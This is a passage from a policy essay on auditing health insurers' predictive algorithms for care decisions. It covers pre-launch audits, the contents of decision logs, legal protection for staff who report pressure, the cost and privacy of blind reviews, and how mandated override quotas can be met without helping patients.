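Outside audits can make a difference before a tool is in use. Tech Policy Press describes how the technology policy group Upturn and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub audited a state's proposed algorithm for allocating home care. They projected that it would cut off more than half of the people already receiving care. After advocates raised this with the state agency, the final version cut off far fewer. The audit was possible because the state was open about its plans. However, the audit tested the algorithm's own results, and an audit before launch cannot detect a target that managers set later.

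### Decision logs and protection for staff

Most of these tests are impossible if the insurer does not record the right events at the time. A useful decision log would contain:

- every prediction, the software version and the answers that produced it;
- who opened the prediction, and when;
- each review date, with any later change and the reason for it;
- the coordinator's decision to approve or refer, and any recommendation to the physician;
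- any request for a supervisor's permission, with the answer;
- the physician's decision and the documents the physician opened;
- the coordinator's standing against any performance goal on that day.

Insurers' systems may already record much of this, but the last item would be new, because it connects a personnel record to a patient's case. The log should also be hard to alter, and the insurer should keep it for at least as long as patients can sue.

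A better log would also record the coordinator's own estimate in every case, entered before the prediction is shown. This would take perhaps a minute per case. The estimate would not be independent if coordinators tried to guess what the software will show, which they could do, especially if a manager compares the two numbers.

Logs won't record a warning a manager gives over the phone, so investigators also need employees who are willing to talk. In KFF Health News' *Attack of the Medicare Machines* (2024), Bob Herman of STAT said some UnitedHealth employees described a "moral crisis". But most of STAT's sources stayed anonymous, which limits how well others can check their accounts.

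US law protects workers who challenge adherence targets unevenly. The False Claims Act forbids employers to retaliate against workers who try to stop or expose fraud on the government. But an adherence target is not necessarily fraud, and none of the coverage rules adopted since 2023 clearly prohibits one. The Act may therefore not protect a coordinator who is fired for revealing a harmful but lawful practice. Labor law may help employees who complain together about targets as a working condition, though it generally excludes supervisors.

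Patient privacy law also affects where staff can take their evidence. A worker who believes in good faith that an employer has acted unlawfully or endangered patients may give medical records to a health oversight agency or to the worker's own lawyer. The rule does not cover giving them to journalists. Some of the most useful documents, such as a list of performance goals, may contain no patient information, but a confidentiality agreement may still deter an employee from sharing them.

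A law designed for this problem would protect anyone who reports pressure to depart from their clinical judgment, even if the pressure breaks no other rule. It would cover contractors' employees as well as the insurer's, since the coordinators may not work for the company that runs the insurance plan. Auditors could also interview staff without managers present and promise them anonymity, as long as the auditors checked the staff's accounts against the logs.

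### Cost, privacy and the trouble with override quotas

The experiments would not be expensive for an insurer. A blind review of 400 files at 30 minutes each takes 200 hours, and 1,200 decisions with varied predictions take another 600. If clinicians cost $100 an hour, the total is $80,000 before the cost of preparing the files. A permanent log and regular reporting would cost more. *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, recommends that states adapt their existing reporting and oversight where possible to limit the burden. Federal auditors who already reread denied requests could also adapt that work by hiding the prediction from some of their reviewers.

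The findings of a test may cost an insurer more than running it. If a blind review finds that a fifth of terminations were wrong, the insurer has reason to repay those patients, and their lawyers will want the results. Insurers may therefore avoid testing unless a regulator requires it or agrees to treat problems they report and correct less harshly than problems they conceal.

To protect patients' privacy, auditors can replace calendar dates with the number of days since admission and still run most of the tests. Only the before-and-after comparison needs the month. Someone could still identify a patient from a small facility or a rare condition, so giving researchers access through a secure system is safer than letting them download a file.

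Staff also have a privacy interest, because a log that shows how long a nurse spent on each case would let her manager demand that she work faster. Regulators could require insurers to withhold the detailed data from line managers and show them only results for large groups.

If a regulator responds to a very low override rate by setting a minimum, a department can meet it without helping the patients who need much longer stays. Suppose reviewers must override the tool in at least 10 percent of cases. A department with 1,000 stays then needs 100 overrides, and the easiest way to get them is to add one day for 100 patients who are about to leave anyway. This does nothing for a patient who needs three more weeks. If the tool was already right in 97 percent of cases, staff can reach 10 percent only by making some decisions worse.

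More overrides do not always make decisions fairer. In Kentucky, judges could depart from bail recommendations based on a risk score. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of Albright's research, judges overrode recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which increased racial disparities in detention.

A regulator could instead set no required rate, draw a random sample of agreements and overrides, and have independent clinicians judge them without seeing the prediction. The insurer would then have to explain each case in which its staff followed a wrong prediction or rejected a correct one.
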